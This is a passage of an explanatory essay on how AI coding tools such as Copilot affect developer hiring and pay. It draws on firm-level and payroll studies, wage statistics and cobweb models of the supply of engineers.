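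Simply comparing adopters with non-adopters would have been misleading because adopters had hired heavily during the 2021 boom. Their hiring therefore had further to fall, but they also kept most of the people they had hired. Around the release of ChatGPT, such a comparison shows adopters' technical hiring falling by about 10% and their technical headcount rising by about 7%, so a researcher could use it to argue either that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them.

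Companies might also reset their hiring budgets around the time of a contract review. Raymond and Dillon tested for this and found that reviews in 2022, before the launch, had no clear effect on technical hiring, and that reviews after the launch did not reduce the hiring of accountants.

### From a 7.6% fall in hiring to 29%

A year after its review, the average company was hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month than it would have if the review had not yet happened. Technical workers include data, security and infrastructure engineers as well as software engineers. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to a fall of 14%.

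That average includes many companies whose decision didn't depend on the review, because they would have bought Copilot anyway or didn't want it. Reaching a review raised the share of companies with Copilot by 21.5 percentage points after a year. If reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole fall in hiring must have come from that fifth or so of companies. The effect on them is therefore

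effect of the review on hiring / effect of the review on adoption.

In the quarterly data, this is −0.073/0.215 = −0.34. The hiring effects are in natural logarithms, and e^(−0.34) = 0.71, so companies that adopted Copilot because of the review cut their hiring by 29%. (The −0.073 is a fall of about 7%, slightly less than in the monthly data.)

The average company hired about 55 technical workers a quarter before Copilot. A 7.6% fall would reduce that to 51, and a 29% fall would reduce it to 39.

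The estimated 29% fall in hiring has a wide 95% confidence interval, from a 61% fall to a 9% rise, because dividing by a small number magnifies the uncertainty. The evidence that Copilot reduced hiring is reasonable, but 29% is only a rough estimate of the reduction.

### Why headcount hardly changed

Raymond and Dillon found no clear change in how many technical workers left or how many the companies employed. The average company had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. A 7.6% cut in hiring means 1.35 fewer hires a month, or about 16 a year, which is about 2% of its technical workers. They estimated that headcount fell 1.6%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Headcount probably fell slightly, but a year was too short for the change to show clearly.

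At companies that adopted Copilot because of the review, a drop from 55 hires a quarter to 39 would mean 64 fewer hires a year, equal to nearly 8% of the technical workforce. That is plausible because it is close to the 9% cut that the gain from autocomplete would allow if demand were fixed.

Companies also seem to have wanted fewer people, rather than struggled to find them. A year after the review, they had about 14% fewer technical jobs on offer, though that estimate is imprecise. Each advertisement stayed up for about as long as before, but vacancies should have taken longer to fill if companies had been searching for scarce AI skills.

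### Fewer junior coders and better-qualified seniors

To find out which jobs were most affected, Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to estimate from LinkedIn job descriptions how much of each job was coding. The share ranged from 47% for software engineers to 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and other products. Hiring fell among juniors in the four occupations with the most coding (software engineering, application development, data engineering and quality assurance), so neither seniority nor the amount of coding was enough by itself to predict where it would fall.

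The drop of roughly 40% in junior software engineering hires applies to companies that adopted AI because of the review, and its confidence interval runs from a 72% fall to a 1% rise. Junior hiring did not fall in technical jobs that involve less coding, such as infrastructure and security, so a general freeze on junior hiring is unlikely to explain the drop. The estimates imply that the share of junior technical hires going into the four coding-heavy occupations fell from 72% to 52%.

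Senior hiring is harder to judge because the estimate for experienced software engineers is a 15% fall, but the data are consistent with anything from a 56% fall to a 64% rise. Experienced hires from outside the company also fell by about 13% after a review. Total experienced hiring held up only because companies filled as many of these jobs internally as before, or perhaps more, so senior developers looking for a new employer may also have faced a weaker market.

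There is stronger evidence that junior hiring fell relative to senior hiring than that senior hiring itself changed. Within the same company, the ratio of junior to senior hires fell by about 15% more in coding-heavy occupations than in other technical ones, and the difference was statistically significant.

Companies also became choosier about the experienced software engineers they hired. After a review, the share of these hires with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher, and they had finished their first degree an average of 1.3 years earlier. These figures are less certain because many online profiles lack education details. Junior hires' qualifications did not detectably change.

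Copilot might also have made offshore engineers more attractive to hire by helping them communicate and understand unfamiliar code. Raymond and Dillon found no sign of hiring shifting to India, the companies' main offshore location. A year after the review, technical hiring was about 6% lower there and 3% lower in the companies' home countries. But the margin of error for India is nearly 40 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed even a large shift.

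### How far the Copilot results apply

The effect on the whole job market could be smaller or larger than these effects inside companies. It could be smaller because a junior whom a large bank no longer hires may find work at a smaller company. It could be larger because companies with Copilot may take customers from rivals, which then hire fewer developers.

The companies were also unusually large and old, averaging 8,284 employees and 47 years in age. A young company with many products left to build might use the same tool to expand.

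The data end in June 2025, when Copilot was still mainly an autocomplete and chat tool. Raymond and Dillon also can't tell whether managers hired less because Copilot saved time or because they expected it to.

Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Raymond has had a Microsoft research fellowship. A fall in junior hiring is awkward publicity for Copilot, but lower staffing costs could help sell it. Outsiders also can't easily check results based on GitHub's private contract records, which is the more practical concern.

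### Payroll records of young workers

More recent evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the American payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could help with.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% after November 2022 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

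As in the Copilot study, the adjustment came through hiring. After 2022, young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, and their departure rate fell at least as much as that of young workers in the least exposed occupations. Dismissals therefore can't explain why the number of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind.

The 19% figure covers many kinds of work, from accounting to customer service, and excluding computer occupations barely changes the results. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported in *Software Developer Jobs Have Dropped 20% Since 2022* (Batycka, 2026).

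The youngest workers are too small a group to explain the whole slowdown in coder employment. They made up 7.4% of ADP's sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*. If their share is similar among coders, losing even a third of them would reduce coder employment by only about 2.5%. Crane and Soto estimate a shortfall of nearly 9%, so many of the missing coders would have to be over 25. Some of those would still count as junior, since the junior software engineers in Raymond and Dillon's study had finished their first degree nearly five years earlier on average.

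The 2026 revision also weakened one of the original results. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations within the same company, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole company equally. They found that employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, which includes software developers, had fallen by about 11% relative to the least exposed fifth. With newer data and better matching of job titles to occupations, the same method gives a relative decline of about 5%, which is not statistically significant. A version with looser rules on company size gives a statistically significant decline of nearly 7%.

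AI-exposed jobs usually require a degree, and controlling for education cuts the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 18 percentage points to 9. Part of the gap may therefore reflect something else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect, if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

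ADP's payroll records and the government's American Community Survey agree more closely in some industries than in others. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap across all industries was 13 percentage points in ADP's records but only 2 in the survey. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, it was 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. The payroll evidence is therefore more convincing for these industries than for the economy as a whole.

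Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found that fewer people were entering junior roles, but they used a third kind of data, American résumés and job postings. Their study compares companies that adopted generative AI with companies that didn't, so it must account for adopters already being on a different path. The three studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement about junior hiring is more persuasive than any one of them alone.

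### Whether the decline began too early

Critics object that the decline started before AI could have caused it. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) cites Iscenko and Curto Millet's argument that broader economic forces may explain weak entry-level hiring. Frank and colleagues found that AI-exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT. Raymond and Dillon's own data show that technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, ten months before companies could buy the business version of Copilot.

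Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends began earlier. Young workers in the most exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020. They had lost that advantage by November 2022 and have lost about another 17 points since. If the decline had only been the end of a boom, it should have stopped once the advantage was gone.

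This is a good reply to the claim that the market was returning to normal, but it doesn't show that AI caused the decline. Interest rates may still explain part of it, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested for them with a measure that mainly reflects how rates affected goods industries before 2020. Remote work is another possible cause, since it may make juniors harder to train. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained the falling share of juniors among new hires better than AI did, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP's records and found the opposite.

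A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt young workers most, because they are looking for their first jobs. But the payroll gap also appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where differences in when people start work matter less.

The Copilot study handles the timing problem best because it compares companies in the same month. From 2022 to 2024, the companies' average technical hiring fell 29%, from 55.3 to 39.2 people a quarter. The estimated effect of adopting Copilot is also 29%, but this is a coincidence. Raymond and Dillon roughly estimate that Copilot caused 19% of the drop if it affected only the companies that adopted it because of a review, and 51% if every adopter reacted as strongly. Even on the higher estimate, about half of the decline had other causes.

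### Why companies stop hiring before they dismiss people

A company can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone, because people regularly leave. At the companies in the Copilot study, about 1.9% of staff left each month in the two years before the launch, or about 21% a year. A company that stopped hiring would need about a year to make the 20% cut that a 25% productivity gain allows when demand is fixed. If it replaced half of those who left, it would need about two years. If it dismissed people instead, it would have to pay severance and would lose staff who know its systems. Dismissals are also harder to reverse than a hiring freeze if the tool works less well than expected.

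A sharp drop in hiring may also be temporary. Suppose a company has 100 developers and replaces the 20% who leave each year. If AI lets it manage with 90, it needs to hire only 10 people in the first year instead of 20, and then 18 a year to stay at 90. Hiring drops by 50% and then recovers to 10% below its old level, so the drop mostly affects people looking for work in that first year. A 40% fall in junior hiring could be such a temporary adjustment, though repeated improvements in AI could prolong it.

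Companies don't always adjust this way. Raymond and Dillon cite research finding that industrial robots in Germany mainly affected young people entering the job market, while automation in the Netherlands displaced existing workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California. Fewer people also quit when few companies are hiring, so a company that wants to cut staff quickly may turn to layoffs.

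### Why novices can gain most from AI and still be hired less

In several experiments, AI sped up novices more than experienced workers. That might seem to make juniors better value, but it also means that a company needs fewer of them to do the same junior work. Raymond and Dillon set this out in a simple formula:

L = m × T / a

L is the number of people needed at a given level, T is the total number of tasks, m is the share of tasks that go to that level, and a is the number of tasks each person completes.

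Suppose a company has 100 tasks and gives 30 to juniors and 70 to seniors, with each person completing one. AI makes juniors 40% more productive and seniors 10%, and the company takes on 10% more work. Here is what happens to the number of people it needs, first with the same division of tasks and then with 25% going to juniors instead of 30%:

| | Junior tasks | Juniors needed | Senior tasks | Seniors needed |
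|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| With AI, same division of tasks | 33 | 24 | 77 | 70 |
| With AI, seniors take over some junior tasks | 27.5 | 20 | 82.5 | 75 |

In the first case, the company needs about a fifth fewer juniors because their productivity has risen more than their workload. In the second case, it needs about a third fewer juniors but more seniors than before.

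Employers might give juniors more work if AI makes them faster, but they also have to compare a junior using AI with a senior using AI. Suppose a task takes a junior eight hours, plus two hours for a senior to explain it and check the result. AI cuts the junior's time to five hours, which makes the junior 60% faster. If the senior could get the same result from an AI tool in two and a half hours, the company would no longer need a junior for the task, and it would save five hours of junior pay for an extra half-hour of the senior's time.

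Junior work is especially easy to hand to an AI tool because much of it consists of separate tasks that a senior developer can specify and check. Experienced engineers mix coding with designing systems and coordinating teams, so their work is harder to divide into separate tasks. Raymond and Dillon suggest this explanation but did not observe who did which tasks.

How people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. In the payroll data, job growth for young workers was slower in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, but not in those where people mostly use it to learn or to improve their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience. The evidence about textbook knowledge is weak, because the link between an occupation's reliance on it and slower job growth for young workers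 is no longer statistically significant after controlling for education.

Employers can also change what a junior job involves. Wang and colleagues analysed about 9.4 million American job postings across all occupations and found that, from late 2023, employers asked for less of the work that AI can speed up. For senior jobs, employers mainly changed which jobs they advertised, while for junior jobs they also rewrote the tasks within similar jobs. Some entry-level positions may therefore survive but involve less routine coding.

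Companies that hire fewer juniors also train fewer future seniors. A company can avoid the problem by recruiting experienced engineers from others, but the industry as a whole can't. Raymond and Dillon note that a resulting shortage of senior engineers could eventually lead companies to change their hiring again.

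## How excess supply affects developers' pay

The last premise of the argument is that a surplus of developers pushes pay down. How far pay falls depends on the value of the least useful work that employers still want done, and on how many developers leave the field rather than accept lower pay.

### Why the least valuable hour sets pay

In a competitive market, pay equals the value of the last hour hired, which economists call the value of the marginal product. An employer who pays $100 an hour keeps buying hours until the next one would bring in less than $100. Developers on more valuable tasks can't get higher pay, because the employer can replace them with equally skilled people from the least valuable tasks.

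An example from an online forum shows how pay can fall while output rises. A programmer finishes one task an hour, and the least valuable task the company assigns is worth $100, so the last hour of work is worth $100. AI then doubles the programmer's output, and the company gets through its more valuable tasks sooner and moves on to tasks worth $40 each. The last hour now produces two of these, so it is worth $80, and pay drops by 20%.

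The average hour can become more valuable even as the last hour becomes less valuable. Suppose the company buys ten hours a week. Without AI, it gets ten tasks worth $100 to $190 each, or $145 on average. With AI, it gets ten more tasks worth $40 to $88 each, or $64 on average. An average hour now produces $145 + $64 = $209 of value, 44% more than before. A company can therefore gain a lot from AI and still have no reason to raise pay.

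Pay falls in this example because everyone gets faster. If only one programmer had doubled their output, the company would still have $100 tasks waiting, and an hour of that programmer's time would be worth $200.

The fall to $40 is also an assumption, and it implies that demand is inelastic. If the value of the last task drops by 60% when output doubles, the price elasticity of demand is ln(2)/ln(2.5), or about 0.76. With an elasticity of 2, the last task would be worth $71 and the last hour of work $141.

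### When pay and headcount both adjust

The earlier headcount formula held pay fixed. Pay can be added to it as follows, with h standing for the elasticity of labour supply:

1. Employers want k × w^(−e) × A^(e−1) developers, as before.
2. The number of people offering to work as developers is c × w^h, where c stands for the size of the pool.
3. Pay settles where the two are equal, so w^(e+h) = (k/c) × A^(e−1).
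4. Since k and c stay the same, the change in the logarithm of pay is (e − 1) × ln(A)/(e + h). The change in the logarithm of jobs is h times as large.

Here are the results of a 25% productivity gain:

| Elasticity of labour supply (h) | Pay, e = 0.5 | Jobs, e = 0.5 | Pay, e = 2 | Jobs, e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20% | 0 | +11.8% | 0 |
| 0.5 | −10.6% | −5.4% | +9.3% | +4.6% |
| 2 | −4.4% | −8.5% | +5.7% | +11.8% |
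| Pay fixed | 0 | −10.6% | 0 | +25% |

In the first row, nobody enters or leaves the occupation, so 100 developers produce 25% more software. With an elasticity of demand of 0.5, customers buy that much only if the price falls to 64% of its old level. Each developer then produces 1.25 times as much at 0.64 times the price, so their output is worth 80% of what it was before.

The lower rows show that when developers leave more readily, pay falls less but more jobs disappear. A small fall in pay is therefore weak evidence that demand for developers has held up.

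If demand for software doesn't respond to price, as in the simplest version of the argument, 20% of the jobs disappear regardless of pay. Pay then has to fall until a fifth of developers leave the occupation, which takes a 36% cut if h is 0.5 and an 11% cut if h is 2.

If demand is elastic, pay rises, but by less than productivity. When e is 2 and h is 0, developers earn 11.8% more for producing 25% more, and buyers get the rest of the gain through prices that are nearly 11% lower. So a programmer who ships much more code for a slightly higher salary hasn't necessarily been hurt by a surplus of programmers.

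The right value of h depends on how long people have to react to a change in pay. Experienced developers have little reason to leave after a modest pay cut, because few other jobs pay as well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the median wage of computer systems analysts, a related occupation, at $105,850 in May 2025, against $135,980 for developers. A typical developer's pay would have to fall 22% before a typical analyst's job paid as well. Over a longer period h is higher, because fewer people train for an occupation whose pay has fallen.

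### How pay can fall even if demand is elastic

The calculations so far assume that the number of people able to do the work stays the same. AI may also let people with less training do it, which would increase c. If c rises by 25% and h is 0.5, pay falls by 20% when e is 0.5 and by 8.5% when e is 2, so more elastic demand makes the fall smaller but doesn't prevent it.

Jobs increase in both cases, by 12% and 20%, because lower pay makes software cheaper. The change in jobs therefore helps to identify why pay fell. Pay and jobs fall together if faster work reduces the demand for developers, but jobs increase as pay falls if more people can do the work. The effects on pay can also cancel out. With an elasticity of demand of 2, a 25% productivity gain and a 25% larger pool of workers would leave pay unchanged and increase jobs by 25%.

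Whether AI makes the pool larger depends on which tasks it takes over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an argument by Autor and Thompson that jobs are bundles of tasks that need different amounts of expertise. If AI takes over the expert tasks, more people can do what remains, so pay may fall. If it takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise, so there may be fewer jobs but higher pay. For example, an AI tool that finds obscure bugs would open up maintenance work to less experienced people, while one that writes only routine code would leave developers with the harder parts of the job.

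Employers don't yet seem to be using AI to fill developer jobs with less trained people. In the first quarter of 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab classed 69.3% of American software development postings as senior and only 4.5% as entry-level. But those postings don't cover people who build their own software as part of another job.

AI can also limit pay directly when it can do a whole task. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 to build a simple website, and a client could get the same site from an AI tool for $100, including the cost of checking it. The freelancer can charge at most $100, however many websites people want. If the job takes five hours by hand, the freelancer earns at most $20 an hour.

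The limit is higher if the tool is unreliable. Suppose it succeeds half the time, and the client hires the freelancer at the usual price whenever it fails. Trying the tool first costs $100 plus half the freelancer's price, which is cheaper than hiring the freelancer directly if the freelancer charges more than $200. If the tool succeeds 90% of the time, that threshold drops to about $111. In general, the most a person can charge is the cost of one AI attempt divided by the AI's success rate. The limit applies to each task separately, so developers can still earn more from tasks that AI can't complete.

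### Kaufman's case that high pay may not last

Some programmers worried about their pay before AI could do much of their work. In *Programmers Should Plan For Lower Pay* (2019), the programmer Jeff Kaufman argued that nobody really understood why programming paid so well, so nobody could be confident that the high pay would last.

Kaufman's main evidence was how little programmers had to give up for their pay. Lawyers need expensive degrees and then face years of competition within their firms. Doctors have restricted entry to their profession but still go through gruelling training. Kaufman's sister, then a medical resident, was working 80-hour weeks after four years of medical school. Kaufman, who had started programming straight after college, was earning more than she was while working 40 hours a week.

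High pay for moderate effort should attract more people until the advantage disappears. Kaufman listed several possible reasons why it hadn't:

- Demand for programming might be growing too fast.
- Few people might be suited to the work.
- Big companies might have to pay enough to stop programmers from founding their own.
- New fields might simply pay well for a while.

Kaufman advised programmers to live on a small part of their income and save the rest, in case they lost their jobs and couldn't find others that paid as well.

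Many replies disputed that there was a mystery. Several people said that programmers earn a lot because they produce a lot, since one program can serve millions of customers. A former Google intern had heard that the company's average engineer generated $1 million a year, but average output doesn't set pay. Another reply pointed out that a shop would soon lose its customers without a janitor, yet janitors earn little because many people can do the work.

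Some people who replied thought programming takes a rare talent. One disagreed, having taught 12 volunteers from the local community, including a 40-year-old beginner and someone without a degree. All of them found programming jobs, at starting salaries of about $115,000 or more. But they were a small and probably unusual group, and they found work in a booming market. Someone else noted that video game studios pay developers less than other companies do, probably because so many developers want to work there. If that is the reason, a larger supply of willing developers does lower pay.

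One person offered to bet up to $1,000, at odds of four to one, that developers' median weekly earnings in 2030 would be no lower than the 2018 figure of $1,864. Kaufman declined because the bet was worth taking only if the chance of a fall was above 20%, and Kaufman's estimate was closer to 15%. The bet also ignored inflation, so developers' real pay could have fallen considerably without Kaufman winning.

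High pay can last even when it is hard to explain, and programmers' pay kept rising for years after the post. But Kaufman's question matters more now that AI can write code. If pay has been high because few people could do the work, AI that lets more people do it could lower pay even if demand keeps growing. If pay has been high because demand was growing fast, it should hold up as long as that growth continues.

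### What average pay shows so far

American developers' pay has not fallen in dollar terms. Median wages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics rose slightly in the year to May 2025:

| Occupation | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | $133,080 | $135,980 | +2.2% |
| Software testers | $102,610 | $104,300 | +1.6% |
| Computer programmers | $98,670 | $100,390 | +1.7% |
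| All workers | $49,500 | $50,980 | +3.0% |

Pay in all three software occupations fell slightly behind the typical worker's, as it would if demand for developers were weakening. But the difference is small, and the figures respond slowly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics pools three years of surveys. The figures for 2024 and 2025 share four of their six survey rounds. The bureau adjusts the older answers for later wage growth, but a sudden change in one occupation could still take time to appear.

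Pay also varies widely within the occupation. A tenth of developers earned less than $82,460 in May 2025 and a tenth earned more than $214,670. The median was $164,550 at software publishers and $132,050 in computer systems design. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, finds that developers' average salary has risen slightly, to about $148,000. Some very high salaries pull that average well above the median for all developers, so gains at the top could raise it even if most developers' pay stayed flat.

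Crane and Soto found no change in the average pay of coders in 2022, after limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of wages. They conclude that the main effect has been on the number of coders employed, though they say the question needs more work.

The pay model indicates roughly how large a fall in pay they might have missed. If weaker demand caused the whole shortfall of nearly 9% in coder jobs, and pay had time to adjust fully, pay would be about 17% lower than otherwise with h at 0.5, but only 4% to 5% lower with h at 2. A 17% fall should have been visible in survey data, but a fall of 4% to 5% spread over three years could easily go unnoticed.

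Payroll records also show much smaller changes in pay than in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay growth between occupations more and less exposed to AI, at any age. After ChatGPT's release, the pay of software developers aged 22 to 25 rose somewhat faster than that of older developers, although the gap later narrowed. But the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income and which an employer can cut more quietly than a salary.

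### How a more senior workforce can hide a fall

Average pay can rise while everyone's pay falls, if the lowest-paid people are the ones who disappear. Suppose a company has 30 juniors earning $90,000 and 70 seniors earning $150,000, an average of $132,000. It then cuts all salaries by 5% and halves the number of juniors:

| | Juniors | Junior pay | Seniors | Senior pay | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
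| Before | 30 | $90,000 | 70 | $150,000 | $132,000 |
| After | 15 | $85,500 | 70 | $142,500 | $132,400 |

Crane and Soto warn that a change in the mix of workers may be hiding a fall in coders' pay. Junior hiring has fallen relative to senior hiring, so average pay probably does make the market look stronger than it is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that young developers' pay may likewise have risen because companies mostly stopped hiring the lower-paid ones.

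By 2025, the senior share of technology job postings had already risen 9 percentage points from its 2019 level, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Most of the corresponding decline was in the mid-level share. The entry-level share fell by only about one point, but it was small to begin with.

A better test compares jobs at the same level of seniority. *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs* (Duprey, 2026) reports an analysis by Indeed that does this for American job postings. Since the start of 2021, advertised pay has risen by about 46% in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include jobs outside software, and by 25% in the least exposed. Among senior jobs alone, the increases were 45% and 28%.

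Indeed also estimates that advertised pay in exposed jobs has risen about 5.7% relative to other jobs since ChatGPT's release. Controlling for seniority reduces the gain to 2.4%, so more than half of it came from the shift towards senior jobs. Duprey interprets most of the gain as a reward for experience in directing AI systems, but the estimates don't show this, because employers may want experienced people for other reasons.

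Even the smaller figure is a rise, which is evidence against a general fall in pay. But Indeed's senior category typically means five or more years of experience, so employers could start asking for twelve years instead of six and the job would still be classed as senior. The Copilot study found a similar shift, with companies hiring experienced engineers who had more education and slightly longer careers. Some of the remaining 2.4% may also reflect a change in who gets hired.

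Following the same people over time avoids the problem. Among workers who stayed with one employer, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that inflation-adjusted base pay grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI. Among new hires, young workers' starting pay showed no clear relationship with AI exposure, while older workers' starting pay rose modestly faster in exposed jobs. The differences are small in both groups.

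An Indeed survey fits this pattern. According to People Matters' *New AI hires earn more while existing employees see little pay growth*, most employers said they offered higher salaries to people with AI skills, but more than half of employees in AI-exposed jobs said their earnings had stayed flat or fallen over the past year. The second finding is hard to interpret without knowing how many people in other jobs would have said the same.

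### Why salaries may fall late

Pay can also take years to respond to a surplus. Employers seldom cut the salaries of people they want to keep, partly because the best developers might leave. According to an estimate in one reply to Kaufman, a replacement programmer needs half a year to learn a company's systems, so paying well to keep the current one can be worthwhile even when many others want the job. Instead of cutting salaries, an employer can freeze them and let inflation reduce their real value.

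If both elasticities are 0.5, a 25% productivity gain eventually lowers real pay by 10.6%. With salaries frozen and prices rising by 3% a year, that fall takes nearly four years. Until then, pay is too high for everyone who wants a job to find one. At first, employers want only 89 developers for every 100 who want to work, which leaves a surplus of 11. Once pay has adjusted, employers want about 95, and the other five no longer want the work at that pay. The slow fall in pay therefore makes job losses larger at first.

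Sticky pay is a plausible explanation for the American data, in which hiring has changed much more than pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention it as one possibility. Another is that AI has taken over both simple and expert tasks, with opposite effects on pay that roughly cancel out. If pay is sticky, developers' salaries should keep falling behind those of other workers over the next few years, but they won't necessarily do so if the effects are cancelling out.

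Freelance rates should react sooner than salaries, because freelancers agree a new price for each job. The official wage survey leaves out the self-employed, so the closest evidence comes from advertisements for jobs that pay by the hour. Indeed Hiring Lab found that advertised pay for hourly jobs of all kinds rose by 1.7% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, compared with 2.9% for salaried jobs. In software development, advertised hourly pay fell, according to the trade publication HR Dive.

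That fall is the most direct sign so far of the predicted pressure on pay, but the evidence is limited because hourly jobs differ from freelance work and the mix of advertised jobs may have changed. Advertised hourly pay also fell in industrial engineering, marketing and sales, so the cause may not be specific to software.

Developers' average pay doesn't reflect the losses of people who can't find developer jobs and take lower-paid work instead. For example, a graduate who takes a $55,000 office job instead of a $90,000 developer job earns 39% less. Indeed Hiring Lab notes that people who start work when hiring is weak may earn less for up to a decade.

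## Why the supply of developers can overshoot demand

A computer science degree takes about four years, so students choose it before they know what the job market will be like when they graduate. If demand for developers has fallen by then, most graduates will still look for developer jobs. Experienced developers are also slow to leave, because few other jobs pay as much. The number of trained developers can therefore keep growing for years after a sudden drop in demand, as premise 4 of the pessimistic argument requires.

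### The cobweb model

Economists call the resulting swings between shortage and surplus a cobweb cycle, after the pattern they make on a supply and demand chart. 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* (2015) summarises the account in a textbook by the economist George Borjas. The account assumes that training takes years and that students choose a career by what it pays today.

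Here is a simple version, with pay in thousands of dollars and graduates in thousands:

- pay = 200 − graduates
- graduates = 0.8 × pay four years earlier + 2

In the first equation, employers pay less when they have more graduates to choose from. In the second, each extra $1,000 of pay attracts 800 more students. The market starts in balance, with 90,000 graduates a year earning $110,000.

Employers then want 20,000 fewer graduates at every level of pay, so the first equation becomes pay = 180 − graduates. Here is what happens:

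| Years after the drop | Pay when these graduates enrolled | Graduates | Pay now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 90 | 74 | 106 |
| 8 | 106 | 86.8 | 93.2 |
| 12 | 93.2 | 76.6 | 103.4 |
| Eventually | 98.9 | 81.1 | 98.9 |

Pay falls by $20,000 at first, although the lasting fall is only about $11,100. The initial fall is larger because the first graduates to face the lower demand had enrolled when pay was $110,000. The low pay then deters so many students that four years later employers are short of graduates and pay rises to $106,000.

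In each round, pay lands on the opposite side of its final level, 0.8 times as far away as in the round before. This is because a $1,000 rise in pay brings 800 more graduates, and each extra thousand graduates lowers pay by $1,000, so the rise leads to an $800 fall. The swings die out if this ratio is below 1, repeat forever if it equals 1 and grow if it is above 1. If a $1,000 rise brought 1,200 more graduates instead of 800, and the market started from the same balance, pay would go to 90, 114, 85.2 and then 119.8.

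Developers work for decades, so new graduates compete with a much larger number of people who already have jobs. The example instead treats each class of graduates as a separate job market. In practice, one class has less effect on pay than in the example, but a surplus takes longer to clear because last year's graduates are still looking for work when this year's arrive.

### What economists learned from engineers

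Much of the research on these cycles is about American engineers. During the 1950s, people complained of a shortage of engineers and scientists that seemed to persist even as pay rose. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, explained that demand kept rising, so pay lagged behind the level needed to end the shortage. Arrow (1958) worked out this explanation mathematically in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*.

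Suppose employers want 10,000 more engineers each year than the year before. A $1,000 pay rise cuts the shortage by 2,000, because it attracts some people to the job and leads employers to want fewer. Employers raise pay by $500 a year for every 1,000 jobs they can't fill. Pay has to rise by $5,000 a year to stop the shortage from growing, and it rises that fast only when 10,000 jobs are unfilled. The shortage therefore grows to 10,000 and stays there as long as demand keeps growing at that rate.

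Arrow assumed that demand was rising, but the same equations work for falling demand. If employers wanted 10,000 fewer engineers each year, there would be a lasting surplus of 10,000, with pay falling by $5,000 a year. Employers are usually slower to cut pay than to raise it, so the surplus would probably be larger. If they adjusted pay at half the speed, it would be 20,000. So a series of AI improvements that each reduced demand for developers could keep a surplus going even if pay kept falling.

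The cobweb model adds the delay in training. Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) applied it to the American engineering market between 1948 and 1972. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) gives the founding of NASA in 1958 as an example of the kind of shock Freeman studied. A sudden rise in demand pushes up pay, and employers complain of a shortage for about four years. Then the students attracted by the high pay graduate, and people start talking about a glut.

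A Virginia Tech thesis, *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), repeated Freeman's analysis and extended it to 1986. The model tracked enrolment accurately throughout. Two of the most important influences on enrolment were spending on research and development and engineers' starting pay relative to other graduates' pay.

That is good evidence that students respond to pay, but it doesn't show whether they consider only current pay. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, tested this with a model in which students consider their expected career earnings. The model also includes the number of engineers already working, which the simple cobweb model does not. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes an earlier version, in which they compared students who looked only at current pay with students who used past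 pay, estimated future pay or both.

Ryoo and Rosen found that enrolment was "remarkably sensitive to career prospects" and that students seemed to look ahead. For example, fewer students entered engineering when many others were already studying it, since they would all graduate into the same market. This weakens the cobweb cycle, because students who expect a shortage or a surplus help prevent it.

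The difference is easy to see in the earlier example. Here is pay after the same drop in demand, for three kinds of students:

| Years after the drop | Students look at current pay | Students average current pay and pay four years earlier | Students predict pay correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 106 | 98 | 98.9 |
| 8 | 93.2 | 102.8 | 98.9 |
| 12 | 103.4 | 97.7 | 98.9 |

Averaging, which is roughly what 80,000 Hours advises students to do, makes the swings much smaller, and correct predictions remove them after the first four years. But pay drops to $90,000 in every case, because students who enrolled before anyone knew that demand would fall couldn't have planned for it.

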